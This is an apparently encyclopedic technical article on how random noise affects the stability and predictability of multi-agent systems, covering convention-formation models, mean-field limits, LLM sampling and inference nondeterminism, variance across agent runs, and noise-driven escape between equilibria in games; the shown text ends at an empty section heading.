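# Noise in multi-agent systems and its effect on stability and predictability

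## What noise, stability and predictability mean for a group of agents

A multi-agent system is a set of agents, such as ants, robots, traders or programs, that act in a shared environment and respond to one another. In many recent systems the agents are LLM agents, which are large language models that act in steps, with tools, memory or messages from other agents. Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, describe teams of robots that work without a central controller. Each robot reacts to its own sensor readings, and the team's behaviour results from these reactions.

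Noise is random variation in the agents' choices, perceptions, learning or surroundings that the model of the system does not determine. For example, a robot's sensors may misread a distance, or its program may tell it to turn through a random angle when it meets an obstacle. A language model usually picks its next word partly at random. Nobody can forecast these events individually, but the group's behavior may still be predictable. The central question is when the randomness of single agents averages out over a group, and when interaction between agents preserves or enlarges it.

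### A group choosing between two conventions

Suppose each of N agents uses one of two equally good conventions, A or B, such as two names for the same object. The state of the group is the set of quantities that describe the whole group at one moment. Here the state is a single number x, the lead of A, which is the share of agents using A minus the share using B. At x = 1 everyone uses A, at x = −1 everyone uses B, and at x = 0 the group is evenly split.

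Jhawar and Guttal (2019), in *Noise-induced Effects in Collective Dynamics and Inferring Local Interactions from Data*, study a model of this kind with three rules. An agent switches convention spontaneously at rate r₁. It copies a randomly chosen agent at rate r₂. When three agents meet and two of them agree, the third joins the majority at rate r₃. In a very large group the lead then changes at the speed

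dx/dt = −2r₁x + (r₃/2)·x(1 − x²).

The first term is the effect of spontaneous switching, which shrinks any lead because more agents leave the larger camp than join it. The second is the effect of majority-following, which enlarges a lead but approaches zero near full agreement, where few dissenters remain to convert. Copying at rate r₂ drops out because its average effect is zero. When an A agent and a B agent meet, each is equally likely to copy the other.

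If r₃ is below 4r₁, every group moves to the even split. Above 4r₁, the even split becomes unstable, so small deviations from it grow, and two new resting states appear at x = ±√(1 − 4r₁/r₃). When r₃ = 16r₁, for example, these are at about ±0.87, with some 93% of agents on one convention. The two states are attractors, meaning that the noise-free system moves towards one of them and stays there. An attractor can also be a set of states, such as a cycle. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the noise-free system ends at that attractor. Here the basin of A is every x above zero, and the basin of B is every x below zero.

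Other models also have a threshold of this sort. *Effect of higher-order interactions on noisy majority-rule dynamics with random group sizes* (Muslim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which randomly drawn groups of agents usually adopt their local majority opinion, but with some probability an outside influence sets the whole group's opinion regardless of what its members held. If the groups have three members and this influence favours neither opinion, the paper's formula puts the threshold at one third, so an even split is unstable whenever fewer than a third of the updates ignore the majority.

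Groups of language models can also have two basins. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found that an agent shown the opinions of all the others picks the first of two opinions with a probability close to ½{1 + tanh[β(x + h)]}, where β is the pull of the majority and h is the model's own leaning. The leaning moves the boundary between the basins away from zero. With one model and one pair of opinions, groups of 50 agents that started evenly split consistently settled on the same side. Nearly all the groups that started at x = −0.8 settled on the other side, and the 25 runs that started at x = −0.4 divided between the two.

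### The noisy equation

A real group of 50 does not glide along a curve. One agent switches, and x jumps by 0.04. The usual way to add chance to the average motion is the equation

dx = f(x) dt + σ g(x) dW.

Here dx is the change in the state over a short time dt. The drift, f(x), is the average push on the group when it is in state x. In the example, f(x) is the right-hand side of the earlier equation. The term dW is a random kick, drawn afresh in each interval from a bell curve with mean zero and variance dt. The number σ sets the overall strength of the noise, and g(x) sets how that strength varies with the state.

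The drift and the noise both follow from the rules for single agents. *Deriving mesoscopic models of collective behaviour for finite populations* (Jhawar, Morris and Guttal, 2018) lists every event that can change the state, with its rate and the size of the jump it causes. The average jump per unit of time gives the drift, and the variance of the jumps gives the noise. For the two conventions, σ is 1/√N and g(x) is proportional to √(2r₁ + (r₂ + r₃/2)(1 − x²)).

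Noise is additive when g is constant, which means the kicks are the same size in every state. If there is also a steady pull towards x = 0, the noise only blurs the attractor, and the group spends its time in a bell-shaped spread around zero that is wider for larger σ. In the convention example, the noise depends on the state. With r₃ = 16r₁ and no copying, the kicks are about 1.6 times as strong at the even split as at either convention, because most meetings near consensus are between agents who already agree, and these meetings change nothing. Copying appears in g but not in f, because it adds randomness but no average push. State-dependent noise can even make a group gather in states where the noise-free equation has no attractor.

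The equation requires that the next step depend only on the present state, that every agent be equally likely to meet every other, and that single jumps be small. Muslim and colleagues warn that rare meetings of very large groups can violate the last condition. LLM agents can violate the first, because what they do depends on what they remember. Including their memories in the state solves this problem. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, do this for agents that meet in pairs, choose between two words and remember their last few meetings. The state is then the share of agents holding each possible memory. A full memory of five meetings, with two words recorded for each, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible contents. A single number, such as the share of agents using one word, therefore no longer describes the group, even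 if it appears sufficient on a chart of word use.

### Averaging over many agents

A mean-field description uses equations for the average behaviour of a very large, well-mixed group. Random fluctuations cancel out in such a group, so the description leaves out the noise term and keeps dx/dt = f(x).

The simplest argument for ignoring noise is that it averages out in large groups. If N agents choose independently and each choice has variance s², the variance of their average is s²/N, so the average typically fluctuates by s/√N. Reducing this fluctuation tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many agents. For example, if each agent tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, the share choosing A typically differs from one half by 5 percentage points among 100 agents and by 0.5 points among 10,000.

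These results assume that agents choose independently. If N choices each have variance s² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is s²[1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N)], which never falls below ρs². With a correlation of only 0.01, the average of a million agents' choices fluctuates about as much as the average of 100 independent ones. Lerman and colleagues considered large correlations unlikely when agents are fairly independent and each acts on a few local facts. Agents that all read the same messages fit that description less well.

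The convention model makes it possible to watch interaction do its work:

- With spontaneous switching alone, the lead fluctuates around zero by about 1/√N.
- With majority-following at r₃ = 3r₁, still below the threshold, the variance is seven times as large, so that 700 agents fluctuate like 100 independent ones. The noise still shrinks as the group grows.
- At r₃ = 16r₁ it does not. Let 10,000 agents start by tossing coins, which typically gives one side a lead of about 0.01. Majority-following raises that lead to 0.5 in a time of about 0.7/r₁, less than an isolated agent takes, on average, to make one spontaneous switch. The lead ends near 0.87 whatever the size of the group.

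In the last case, a larger group only delays the outcome, and the delay is small because it grows with the logarithm of N. Simulations of 10,000 agents in *Dynamics of Majority Rule on Hypergraphs* (2021) show the same sensitivity. When the group starts almost evenly split, early fluctuations make the whole run unfold earlier or later than on the mean-field curve.

But if the agents have a built-in leaning, the even split lies a fixed distance inside one basin, and as the group grows, chance fluctuations of size 1/√N become too small to carry it across the boundary. This fits Flint and colleagues' finding that early chance dominated small groups of language models, while above some size every group that reached agreement settled on the same word.

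The number of contacts each agent has also affects whether fluctuations persist in large groups. In the herding model of *Continuous transition from the extensive to the non-extensive statistics* (2014), agents copy their contacts, and the noise contains a term proportional to the average number of contacts divided by the number of agents. The fluctuations approach zero as the group grows if the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the group, but they persist at any group size if it grows in proportion.

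Even where the mean-field description is sound, it holds only for a finite period. Kara and Martins (2023), in *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability*, give a short proof that over any fixed period, a large enough group will stay arbitrarily close to the noise-free path with probability close to one. Their bound on the variance at time t is (2λ/N)·t·e^(2Lt), where N is the number of agents, λ is how often each agent reconsiders, and L is how sharply the drift can change with the state. The bound falls with N but grows exponentially with time, so multiplying the number of agents by ten adds only a fixed amount to the period it covers. This is a worst case, and a group resting near an attractor fluctuates far less.

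### Three meanings of stability

A resting state is locally stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. Small deviations shrink if the slope of f at that state is negative. At either convention, with r₃ = 16r₁, the slope is −12r₁, so a small deviation falls to about a third of its size in one twelfth of the time an isolated agent takes to switch.

The slope does not measure how the group responds to large disturbances. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020), a study of climate tipping, uses basin stability, the probability that a system returns to a given attractor after a disturbance that may be large. If a shock can move the convention group to any x between −1 and 1 with equal chance, each convention has a basin stability of one half, however steep the slope. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*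 (2026) reports an experiment in which all 24 language-model agents held a convention until six became committed to a rival. After 162 interactions, the rival had completely replaced it. This was one run of one model, and the six committed agents applied continuous pressure rather than a single shock. The run illustrates the difference between small and large disturbances but does not measure how often a convention is replaced.

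A second meaning of stability is a long residence time, which is the average time a noisy system stays near one attractor before leaving. Jhawar and Guttal simulated 50 agents under the three rules above. The group reached near-complete agreement but kept switching between two conventions, so neither lasted even though both were locally stable. Residence times typically rise steeply as noise weakens, and noise under these rules is weaker in larger groups, so a group of 10,000 could keep one convention for longer than anyone would observe it.

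People also call a system stable when repeated runs give the same result. The group of 10,000 is not stable in this sense if it starts from an even split, because half of the runs end at A and the other half at B. It is still stable in the other two senses, since in each run it recovers from small disturbances and stays where it is for a very long time. If it starts at x = 0.5 instead, practically every run ends at A. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this consistency for single AI agents. They repeat a task, find the success rate p and compute (2p − 1)², which is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if they divide evenly. The same formula works for a group if p is the share of runs that end at A.

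Estimating p takes more than a handful of runs. In the *Benchmarking* experiments, the model Qwen2.5-7B reached a convention with only two of three random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random draws). Three runs are too few to distinguish a failure rate of one in three from one in ten, and an experimenter who ran only one of the successful seeds would have missed the failure.

### Two levels of predictability

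Run-level predictability is being able to say what one particular run will do. Distribution-level predictability is being able to say how often each outcome will occur over many runs. (Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" for something else, namely whether an agent's stated confidence matches its rate of success.)

Meteorologists have long made a similar distinction. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, separated predictions of the first kind, which concern the order in which states follow one another, from predictions of the second kind, such as how the statistics of the weather would differ if carbon dioxide doubled. Small errors in a forecast doubled about every three days, which limited forecasts of day-to-day weather to a few weeks. Small differences grow this way even without noise, and their growth does not affect the question about carbon dioxide. Lorenz's distinction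 only loosely matches the one between runs and distributions, since he also counted a forecast of next century's average weather as a prediction of the first kind.

When 10,000 agents start at an even split, nobody can predict which side will win a particular run, but the distribution of outcomes is known exactly because, by symmetry, half of the runs go each way. The average lead over all runs stays at zero, even though no single run stays there. This is why Lerman and colleagues restrict the mean-field shortcut to distributions with a single sharp peak. Once one side leads by 0.5, the winner of that run is easy to predict, so the predictability of a run depends on when the forecast is made as well as on the system. With 50 agents, the present convention is a good guide to the next few moments but not to the distant future, though over a long enough period the group will spend about half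 its time at each convention.

It is also possible to predict what one run will do without knowing the distribution of outcomes across runs. Someone who has watched one group use A every day for a year can safely forecast A for tomorrow, but has almost no idea how often a new group would settle on B. Lorenz called a system "almost intransitive" if one set of statistics can persist in it for a long time but not forever. He concluded that the easier it is to predict the course of such a climate, the harder it is to predict its long-term statistics, because a simulation has to outlast the persistence before its statistics are reliable. The same difficulty arises for a group of agents with a long residence time in one convention. Its log may contain millions of interactions and still provide only one observation of which convention wins, so getting a second observation requires restarting the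 group.

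## Where randomness enters a system of AI agents

Restarting a group of agents from the same state gives a new outcome only if something random differs between the two runs. With LLM agents, the difference can arise inside a single model, in the servers that run it, in the tools and web pages it uses, or in the timing and order of the agents' actions. Agents that are still learning also deliberately randomize their choices, which is called exploration, and their training updates contain random errors.

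### Sampling the next token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, the logit. The softmax formula then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the sampling temperature, and the software draws the next token at random with these probabilities. For example, an agent about to write what it will do with a file might have only three plausible next tokens, "search", "check" and "open", with logits 2, 1 and 0.

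| Temperature | "search" | "check" | "open" | Chance that two runs pick the same token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so the software takes the token with the highest logit. At any other temperature, a fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable. Either way, two runs will match only if the logits are the same in both.

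### Rounding and server load

The logits often differ slightly, even for the same input. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,230. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, a program that added the same eight numbers in random orders produced 102 different totals, although the exact sum is zero.

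Thinking Machines Lab found that batching is the main reason the same prompt can produce varying outputs. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software splits up long sums differently for batches of different sizes, so the logits for a prompt can change slightly with how busy the server is. Someone who knew every request on the server could reproduce the output exactly, but the effect of the other requests is noise to a user who sees only their own. The variation is commonly attributed to parallel processors finishing their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, but when the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical.

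To measure the effect, the laboratory asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The responses diverged further after that, and the most common complete answer appeared only 78 times.

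*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) traces tiny changes as they pass through a model's layers. Below a certain size, rounding erases the change and the output stays identical to the last bit. Somewhat larger changes can grow enormously in the early layers, making the output jump erratically. The output follows the change smoothly only when the change is larger still. Higher numerical precision moved these boundaries but did not remove them.

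A jump changes the text only if the two highest logits are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie and shifted the model's input by up to a hundred-millionth. The top token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points. On their ordinary prompts, the average gap between the top two logits was 0.5 to 1.0, so any one token is unlikely to change, but the chance that at least one does is higher in a long answer. The paper also attributes many failures of multi-agent systems to rounding, but this remains a conjecture because its experiments test only single models.

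Near-ties between tokens matter more at temperature 0. If rounding moves the gap between the top two tokens' logits from +0.01 to −0.01, the first token's probability falls from 50.25% to 49.75% at temperature 1, but from 100% to 0% at temperature 0.

The engineering fix is to run the sums for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With this batch-invariant software, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, though a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, adopted the approach, and that a single request needing it could cut the output speed of a whole batch by 56%.

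By November 2026, deterministic inference had become much faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed in *Detent* that many fast routines already give the same result for an input whatever batch it is in, and that results vary because software switches between routines as the batch changes. Fixing the few values that control the switching gave identical outputs at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. Without this fix, a change in server load alone changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems under SGLang's standard settings. The guarantee of identical outputs applies to one model on one hardware and software setup, and making a run repeatable does not by itself make a group of agents predictable.

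### How one token changes a whole run

In a chat, a different token may change only the wording, but an agent acts on what it writes, and the results of its actions become part of its next input. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the same programming task. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

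One experiment tested three models on 500 programming tasks, using two scaffolds (the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results) and two temperatures. Each combination attempted every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. For the model DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the median position at which two runs first differed was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. If the chance of a split were the same at every token, it would be about 13% per token at temperature 1.0 and 1.2% at temperature 0. Temperature 0 delayed the split, but these runs were long enough for one to happen anyway.

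The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, depending on the setup. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation of the scores for any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and it lowered the average score of DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%.

These totals hide most of the randomness because they average over 500 tasks. With the other scaffold, at its usual temperature, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Yet in five attempts it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once and only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of tasks had mixed results. The overall score is predictable to within a few points, but the result on any of the mixed tasks is not. On an office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), picked out to illustrate the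 problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 across three attempts from an identical starting state.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, looked at which parts of an agent's behaviour vary. Six models carried out 19 tasks ten times each at temperature 1.0, which gave 1,140 records. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. Two measures compare each pair of runs:

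- The similarity of the tool sequences is one minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. It averaged 0.87.
- The consistency of the arguments, meaning the values an agent passes to a tool, is the share of values that the two runs have in common at each step. It averaged 0.69.

The final answers matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons. When tool use diverged, it did so in the first two steps 60% of the time, which is less striking given that even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average. Runs were correct 90.2% of the time where tool sequences were most consistent and 61.2% of the time where they were least consistent. Variation in the tool-call arguments had no clear relation to success. That may not hold in a group of agents, where an argument is often a message whose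 wording becomes part of another agent's input.

### Tools, timing and changing surroundings

Randomness outside the model is harder to remove. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran three models on a set of desktop computer tasks at temperature 0 with batch-invariant software, and repeated runs of the same task still had different outcomes. The model UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded in 29.0% of its runs but solved only 20.5% of tasks in all three runs. These figures would be equal if each task had the same outcome every time. A deterministic model gives the same output for the same input, so the remaining variation presumably came from differences in what appeared on the screen and when.

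In a second experiment, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the screen. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. The drop for GPT-5 was smaller and not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's share hardly changed. Live websites vary in more than appearance. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) mentions A/B tests, which show different visitors different versions of a page, as well as personalisation, limits on request rates and bot defences.

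Delays are another source of randomness, because events continue while a model is computing. Many tests of agents leave this out by freezing the environment until the agent acts. In *Gaia2*, by Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), the simulated clock keeps running, so an email can arrive while the agent is still reasoning. One task is to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes. If a reply comes close to the deadline, a short network delay can determine whether the agent sees it before ordering. The benchmark also has a version with deliberate noise, in which tools fail at random, their input formats change and spam arrives.

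When several agents share data, delays can create errors that no agent would make alone. Suppose two agents both read a budget of 100, each spend 30, and each write back 70. The record now shows 70, although only 40 is left. *S-Bus* (2026) defines this as a structural race condition, in which two agents read the same version of the shared data and both write changes based on it, without rereading after the first write. If one agent had started slightly later, it would have read 70 and written 40.

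### The order in which agents act

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested the effect of speaking order in debates between two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds at temperature 0 and then decided by majority vote. Across ten combinations of models and 798 questions, the stronger model's answer prevailed in 79.8% of disagreements when it spoke first and in 58.8% when it spoke last. Order had a much smaller effect on the team's accuracy, which was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

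Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, tested four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, in all 24 possible orders on 5,760 invented loan applications. Approval rates were lowest with the risk manager first and highest with the data scientist first. The size of the effect is uncertain, because for large models the paper gives a range of 14 percentage points in one passage and more than 21 in another. Order no longer mattered when the agents judged each application without seeing one another's opinions and a further model combined them. A drawback was that, with the smallest model, the combined system approved about 98% of applications.

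The experimenters chose the speaking order in both studies, so it was not noise. In many real systems, the agent that finishes first speaks first. Network delays then help set the order, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change the decision.

### Why apparent randomness is not usable randomness

Some tasks require an agent to act at random with particular probabilities. A guard who always inspects the same door, for example, is easy to avoid. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM agents are poorly suited to such tasks, even though their behaviour varies from run to run. The researchers told models to inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker who knows the inspection frequencies will choose the server that the agent inspects least. This attack succeeds 75% of the time against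 a truly uniform choice, but would have succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time against three Gemini models, because each model almost never inspected at least one of the servers.

The variation in a model's output reflects the probabilities it learned in training, which may not match those in its instructions. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit without letting it reason first, it put 66% of the probability on one digit and 31% on another. Two copies drawing independently would pick the same digit about 54% of the time, compared with 10% for fair draws. The base version, before the training that makes it an assistant, put at most 14% on any digit. Changing the temperature did not solve the problem. Temperature flattens or sharpens the learned preferences without changing their order, and at very high settings the models often failed to give a valid answer.

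The models did much better when the researchers supplied the randomness. Qwen3 models with four billion or more parameters could turn a random number between 0 and 1 into a digit with no detectable bias. Models were less reliable when they wrote their own random-number programs. Each program ran in a fresh environment that apparently started from the same hidden seed, so separate calls returned the same value. Using the clock as the seed helped, but calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers.

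### Independent and shared noise

The hidden seed is an extreme case of noise that agents share. Suppose 10,000 agents each toss their own coin to choose between conventions A and B. They start almost evenly split. If they all use the result of one coin toss instead, they all start on A in half of the runs and on B in the other half. An observer who followed a single agent would see it choose A half the time in both cases, and would have to compare several agents within the same run to tell the cases apart.

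Shared noise is one source of the correlation that keeps a large group's average fluctuating. If each agent's choice has an independent random part with variance a² and a shared random part with variance c², the correlation between two agents' choices is c²/(a² + c²). The variance of the average then never falls below c². In the noisy equation for the group's lead, shared noise adds a second random term whose strength does not depend on the group's size, N. A mean-field description that omits this term can therefore fail however large the group is.

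Token sampling is normally independent across agents, because each call makes its own random draws. A tool failure or a changed web page affects every agent that relies on it. Noise from server load is probably partly shared, because all agents on a server are under the same load, but the load changes an agent's token only when its top candidates are nearly tied. A shared bias, such as a common preference for one digit, differs from shared noise because it pushes every run in the same direction, which shifts the average outcome without making runs differ.

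Interaction can also turn independent noise into shared noise. In the debates Xu and colleagues ran, only the first speaker's opening answer was independent of the others, and any randomness in sampling that answer affected what the other two agents read. In the loan experiments of Bajaj and colleagues, large models acting in sequence agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Some of this agreement would have occurred anyway, since all four agents ran on the same model. But to the extent that later agents follow the first, four agents average out little more noise than one.

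## How random shocks move a group from one stable state to another

A group near an attractor constantly receives small shocks, and the drift usually pulls it back. Occasionally, enough shocks push in the same direction to carry the group out of its basin, and it settles at a different attractor. This process, called noise-driven escape, requires no change in the agents' rules or surroundings.

### How long a group stays at one attractor

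The standard example has the drift f(x) = x − x³, which is also the drift of the convention model after a change in the units of x and time. The attractors are x = 1 and x = −1, and the boundary between their basins is x = 0. This drift is the downhill slope of a landscape, f(x) = −V′(x), with

V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2.

The attractors are the bottoms of two valleys, at height −1/4. The boundary is the top of the hill between them, at height 0, so the barrier is 1/4. With random kicks of constant strength the equation becomes

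dx = −V′(x) dt + √(2D) dW,

where D measures the strength of the noise. If D is small compared with the barrier, Kramers' formula gives the average time to get from a valley bottom at a, over the hilltop at b, to the other valley:

mean escape time ≈ 2π/√(V″(a)·|V″(b)|) × exp([V(b) − V(a)]/D).

V″, the curvature of the landscape, is 2 at the bottom and −1 at the top, so the factor in front of the exponential is 2π/√2, or about 4.44. At D = 0.05, the exponent is 5 and the mean escape time is about 660. Halving the noise doubles the exponent to 10 and raises the mean escape time to about 98,000.

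| D | Typical fluctuation around the attractor | Mean escape time | Chance of an escape within 1,000 time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 660 | 78% |
| 0.025 | 0.11 | 98,000 | 1% |
| 0.0125 | 0.08 | 2.2 billion | 0.00005% |

The group stays in its stable state about 150 times as long in the second row as in the first, though an observer would see little difference between the two. The fluctuations shrink by less than a third, and the group recovers from a small disturbance equally fast in both cases because the slope of the drift at the attractor is −2 regardless of the noise.

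The last column relies on a result in *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) that escape times follow an exponential distribution when noise is weak. This means the group has the same small chance of escaping in each equal interval of time. A group that has stayed in one valley for 50,000 time units is therefore no more likely to leave in the next interval than one that has just arrived. Where the group starts within the valley also hardly affects the escape time because, as *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) explains, the group spends nearly all of that time waiting at the bottom and little of it crossing.

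A state can therefore look permanent in every test and still end later. If engineers run ten tests of 1,000 time units each at D = 0.025, there is a 90% chance that they never see a switch. If they then run 100 copies of the system for 1,000 units each, the chance that at least one copy switches is 64%. Seeing no escape over a total time T rules out, with 95% confidence, only mean escape times shorter than about T/3. Recovery tests would give no warning here, because the valley does not change before the switch.

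When agents err independently, D is proportional to 1/N, so the exponent grows in proportion to the number of agents, N. For the convention model with r₃ = 16r₁ and no copying, the rates of the individual events give an exponent of about 0.15N. A group of 50 therefore keeps one convention for roughly 2,000 times as long as an isolated agent waits before switching spontaneously, and a group of 100 keeps it for about 3 million times as long.

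### The most likely way out

Kramers' formula needs a landscape, and most systems with more than one variable do not have one. Their drift may contain a rotation, for example, which no slope can produce. Freidlin and Wentzell's theory covers these systems too. It assigns a cost to every path the group could take, according to how hard the noise has to push to keep the group on it:

I = ½ ∫ (actual velocity − drift)² dt.

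When noise is weak, the probability that the group stays close to a given path is roughly exp(−I/2D), where D is the noise intensity and I is the path's action, a measure of how far the path departs from the drift. A path that follows the drift has zero action. Small differences in action make large differences in probability, so almost every escape follows the path out of the basin with the least action. *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* (2015) defines a state's quasi-potential as the least action of any path to it from the stable state. The quasi-potential replaces the height of the landscape, and its lowest value on the basin's boundary sets the exponent of the mean escape time.

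In the double well, the group's most likely path up the hill climbs at the same speed at which the drift would carry it back down. The action of this path, a measure of how unlikely it is, equals 1/2, and dividing that by 2D gives the exponent in Kramers' formula. Climbing twice as fast requires stronger kicks, and climbing half as fast means resisting the drift for longer. Either change raises the action to 9/16, which makes the path about 3.5 times less likely at D = 0.025.

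The timing of an escape is thus unpredictable, but its route is fairly predictable. If one point on the boundary is easier to reach than all others, crossings concentrate there as the noise weakens. Berglund notes that the theory gives the exponent in the escape time but not the factor in front, so it can show that one state lasts vastly longer than another without determining whether the shorter time is 1,000 or 5,000.

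### Rare mistakes in a stag hunt

Foster and Young (1990) brought this approach into game theory in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. They defined a kind of stability for systems under continual random shocks and showed that it differs from being an attractor. A game may have several attractors, but as the shocks become rarer the group usually spends almost all its time at one of them, called the stochastically stable state. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993), a finite group of players tends towards whichever strategy is currently more successful, but any player may deviate at random in any period.

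In a stag hunt, for example, twenty players each choose between hunting stag and hunting hare, and each earns the average payoff from being paired with the other 19. Two stag hunters get 4 each, a stag hunter paired with a hare hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter always gets 3. The group has an attractor where everyone hunts stag and another where everyone hunts hare, because nobody gains by being the only one to change, though everyone earns more when all hunt stag.

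If a share p of the others hunt stag, hunting stag yields 4p on average, which is more than 3 only if p is above three quarters. A player therefore prefers stag only if at least 15 of the other 19 hunt it.

Suppose all 20 players hunt stag and some switch to hare by mistake. After four mistakes, each remaining stag hunter still sees 15 others hunting stag and continues. After five, each sees only 14 and would do better with hare. If one of them reconsiders before the mistaken players correct themselves, the rest follow until everyone hunts hare. If everyone starts out hunting hare, 15 players must switch to stag by mistake before a remaining hare hunter sees enough stag hunters to join them. Both sets of mistakes lead to the same state, with 15 stag hunters and five hare hunters, but reaching it from hare hunting takes three times as many mistakes.

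If each player errs independently with probability 1% per round, five or more err in the same round about once in 730,000 rounds, and fifteen or more err together about once in 7 × 10²⁵ rounds. In the long run, the group spends almost all its time hunting hare, and the share of time it spends hunting stag falls to zero as mistakes become rarer. This makes hare hunting stochastically stable, even though its payoff is lower.

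The prediction becomes sharper as mistakes become rarer, but takes longer to come true. At a mistake rate of 0.1%, a group that starts out hunting stag will keep doing so for tens of billions of rounds. If players are slow to correct mistakes, the mistakes need not happen in the same round to shift the group, because the shift depends on how many are uncorrected at once. Agents that store an error in memory and keep acting on it would make an escape more likely than estimated from a single round's mistakes.

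### Counting mistakes along the cheapest path

*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) gives the general rule for two actions in a group of N players. If an action becomes the better choice once a share q of the other players use it, establishing it takes about q(N − 1) mistakes and removing it takes about (1 − q)(N − 1), both rounded up. For hare, q is one quarter, so establishing it takes 5 mistakes and removing it takes 15. The action with q below one half is stochastically stable in a large enough group.

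That action, hare, is also risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice against a partner who picks either action with equal probability. Against such a partner, hare has an expected payoff of 3 and stag has 2. Stag is payoff-dominant because it gives the higher payoff when everyone adopts it. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, the link between stochastic stability and risk dominance in games of this type holds for a wide range of rules for how players adjust. One example is Young's 1993 model, which Weidenholzer also describes. Its players see only a random sample of recent play, and they too end up at the risk-dominant convention.

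With more than two attractors, one has to compare whole routes. Suppose that moving from convention A directly to C takes ten mistakes at once, but that five mistakes lead from A to an intermediate convention B and five more lead from B to C. Both routes take ten mistakes, but at a mistake rate of 1% the direct route has a probability on the order of 10⁻²⁰ per round, while each shorter step has a probability on the order of 10⁻¹⁰. The group can stay at B for any length of time before the second step, provided that falling back to A also takes at least five mistakes. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, used this observation to develop a method for showing that a convention is stochastically stable. It is enough to show that leaving the convention takes more mistakes than reaching it from anywhere else, after reducing the count for reaching it to allow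 for intermediate stops.

Differences between agents can be enough to create intermediate states. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) studies a population with differing attitudes to risk. Besides the two states in which everyone uses the same action, there can also be a polarised state in which each subpopulation keeps to its own action. When all agents have the same attitude, as in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), the analysis only has to compare the barriers to leaving two states. With a third state, it has to include the barriers along all the routes between them. *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory* (2026) describes a procedure for any number of attractors that uses the barriers between pairs to calculate the long-run share of time spent at each.

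### Who meets whom

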